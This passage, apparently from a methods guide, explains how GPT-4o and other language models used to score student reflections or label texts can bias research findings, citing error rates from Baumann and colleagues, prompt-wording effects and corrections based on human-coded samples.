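Adjusting the scores for length could remove a real effect, because a workshop that teaches students to consider the other person's side may make their reflections both longer and deeper. It is safer to have people code a random sample from each group, without knowing which group a text comes from, and subtract GPT-4o's average error in each group from that group's scores. This takes a fair amount of work, because even with 50 human-coded reflections per group and errors with a standard deviation of 0.6, the correction alone would have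 a margin of error of about 0.24 points, nearly as large as the false effect.

In the French study, even a small scoring error could have affected the result. Students who attended the lesson averaged 11.38 out of 20 on the science problems, compared with 10.29 for the others (p = 0.04). The difference is 0.11 points per answer on the 0-to-2 scale, so GPT-4o could have produced all of it by giving the lesson group one undeserved point in every nine answers. A check on 70 answers could easily miss an error of that size, and the paper reports agreement for all the students together rather than for each group.

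There is no evidence that this happened. The study's main findings don't depend on GPT-4o's scores, because the researchers recorded students' behavior directly. For example, students who took the lesson asked follow-up questions after 59% of the vague prompts they accepted, compared with 28% for the other students. But the difference in scores needs a correction for each group.

*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) used eight language models to rescore student essays from a randomized trial of a literacy program. Human scores had given an effect size of 0.44 for argumentative writing in social studies. Scores from all eight models also showed a significant positive effect, but its size varied substantially between models. The choice of model would not have changed a school's conclusion about whether the program works, but it might have changed its decision about whether the program is worth the money.

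### How the choice of model and prompt changes conclusions

Researchers choose a model, write a prompt and decide whether to include examples. Several combinations are usually reasonable, and they can lead to different findings. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens by repeating 37 labeling tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 models, including GPT-4o, and at least five prompts per task. Most of the texts were of kinds such as tweets, news articles and party manifestos.

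They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, once with human labels and once with each set of model labels. GPT-4o's labels led to these errors:

| Error | Rate |
|---|---|
| Finding a difference when the human labels showed none | 26.3% |
| Missing a difference that the human labels showed | 31.7% |
| Finding a difference in the opposite direction | 4.3% |

The first rate applies when there is no difference in the human labels, and the other two apply when there is one. GPT-4o's error rate averaged over the two situations is 31%, the lowest of the 18 models. Random guessing would give about 62%.

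Some of these errors come from the strict cutoff for significance. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.049 and GPT-4o's give 0.051, the result counts as an error even though the two values are nearly the same. Errors were most common near the cutoff, but they also occurred well away from it. When GPT-4o found the right difference, it misestimated the size by about 40% on average. The team had removed texts on which the human coders disagreed, so the task may have been easier than scoring ordinary reflections.

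A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get it by picking the most convenient model and prompt. Baumann and colleagues could produce a false difference this way for 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. Some of their 18 models were very small, but with only the seven best, the figure was still about 70%. Someone with no bad intentions can do a milder version of this by trying six prompts and keeping the one whose results "make sense".

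No general style of prompt prevented the problem, and whether the prompt was detailed or included examples explained very little of the variation in errors. Individual changes in wording can still have large effects. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), using synonyms moved a model's annotations by only about 3 percentage points, but rearranging the clauses of the prompt moved them by 8 to 28 points compared with the other versions. The order of the answer options can also matter. *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025) used Llama models to classify research papers and then related the labels to citations. With the 70-billion-parameter model, reversing the order of the options eliminated a significant effect. For a reflection rubric, the equivalent would be listing critical reflection first instead of last.

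Human codes gave the best protection against false findings. Baumann and colleagues got false positives about 10% of the time with 100 human codes and no model labels, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. The statistical corrections reduced false positives to the intended level, but they increased the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. In the example of the 2,000 reflections, the corrected interval was nearly three times as wide as the uncorrected one, so a small real difference between two courses would be much harder to detect.

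Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their model and prompts before they start and report results for every combination they try. Researchers using GPT-4o should also record the model snapshot. A finding that holds across several prompts is more credible than one that depends on a single wording. But a preference for long texts could persist across every wording, so researchers would still need human-coded texts from each group.
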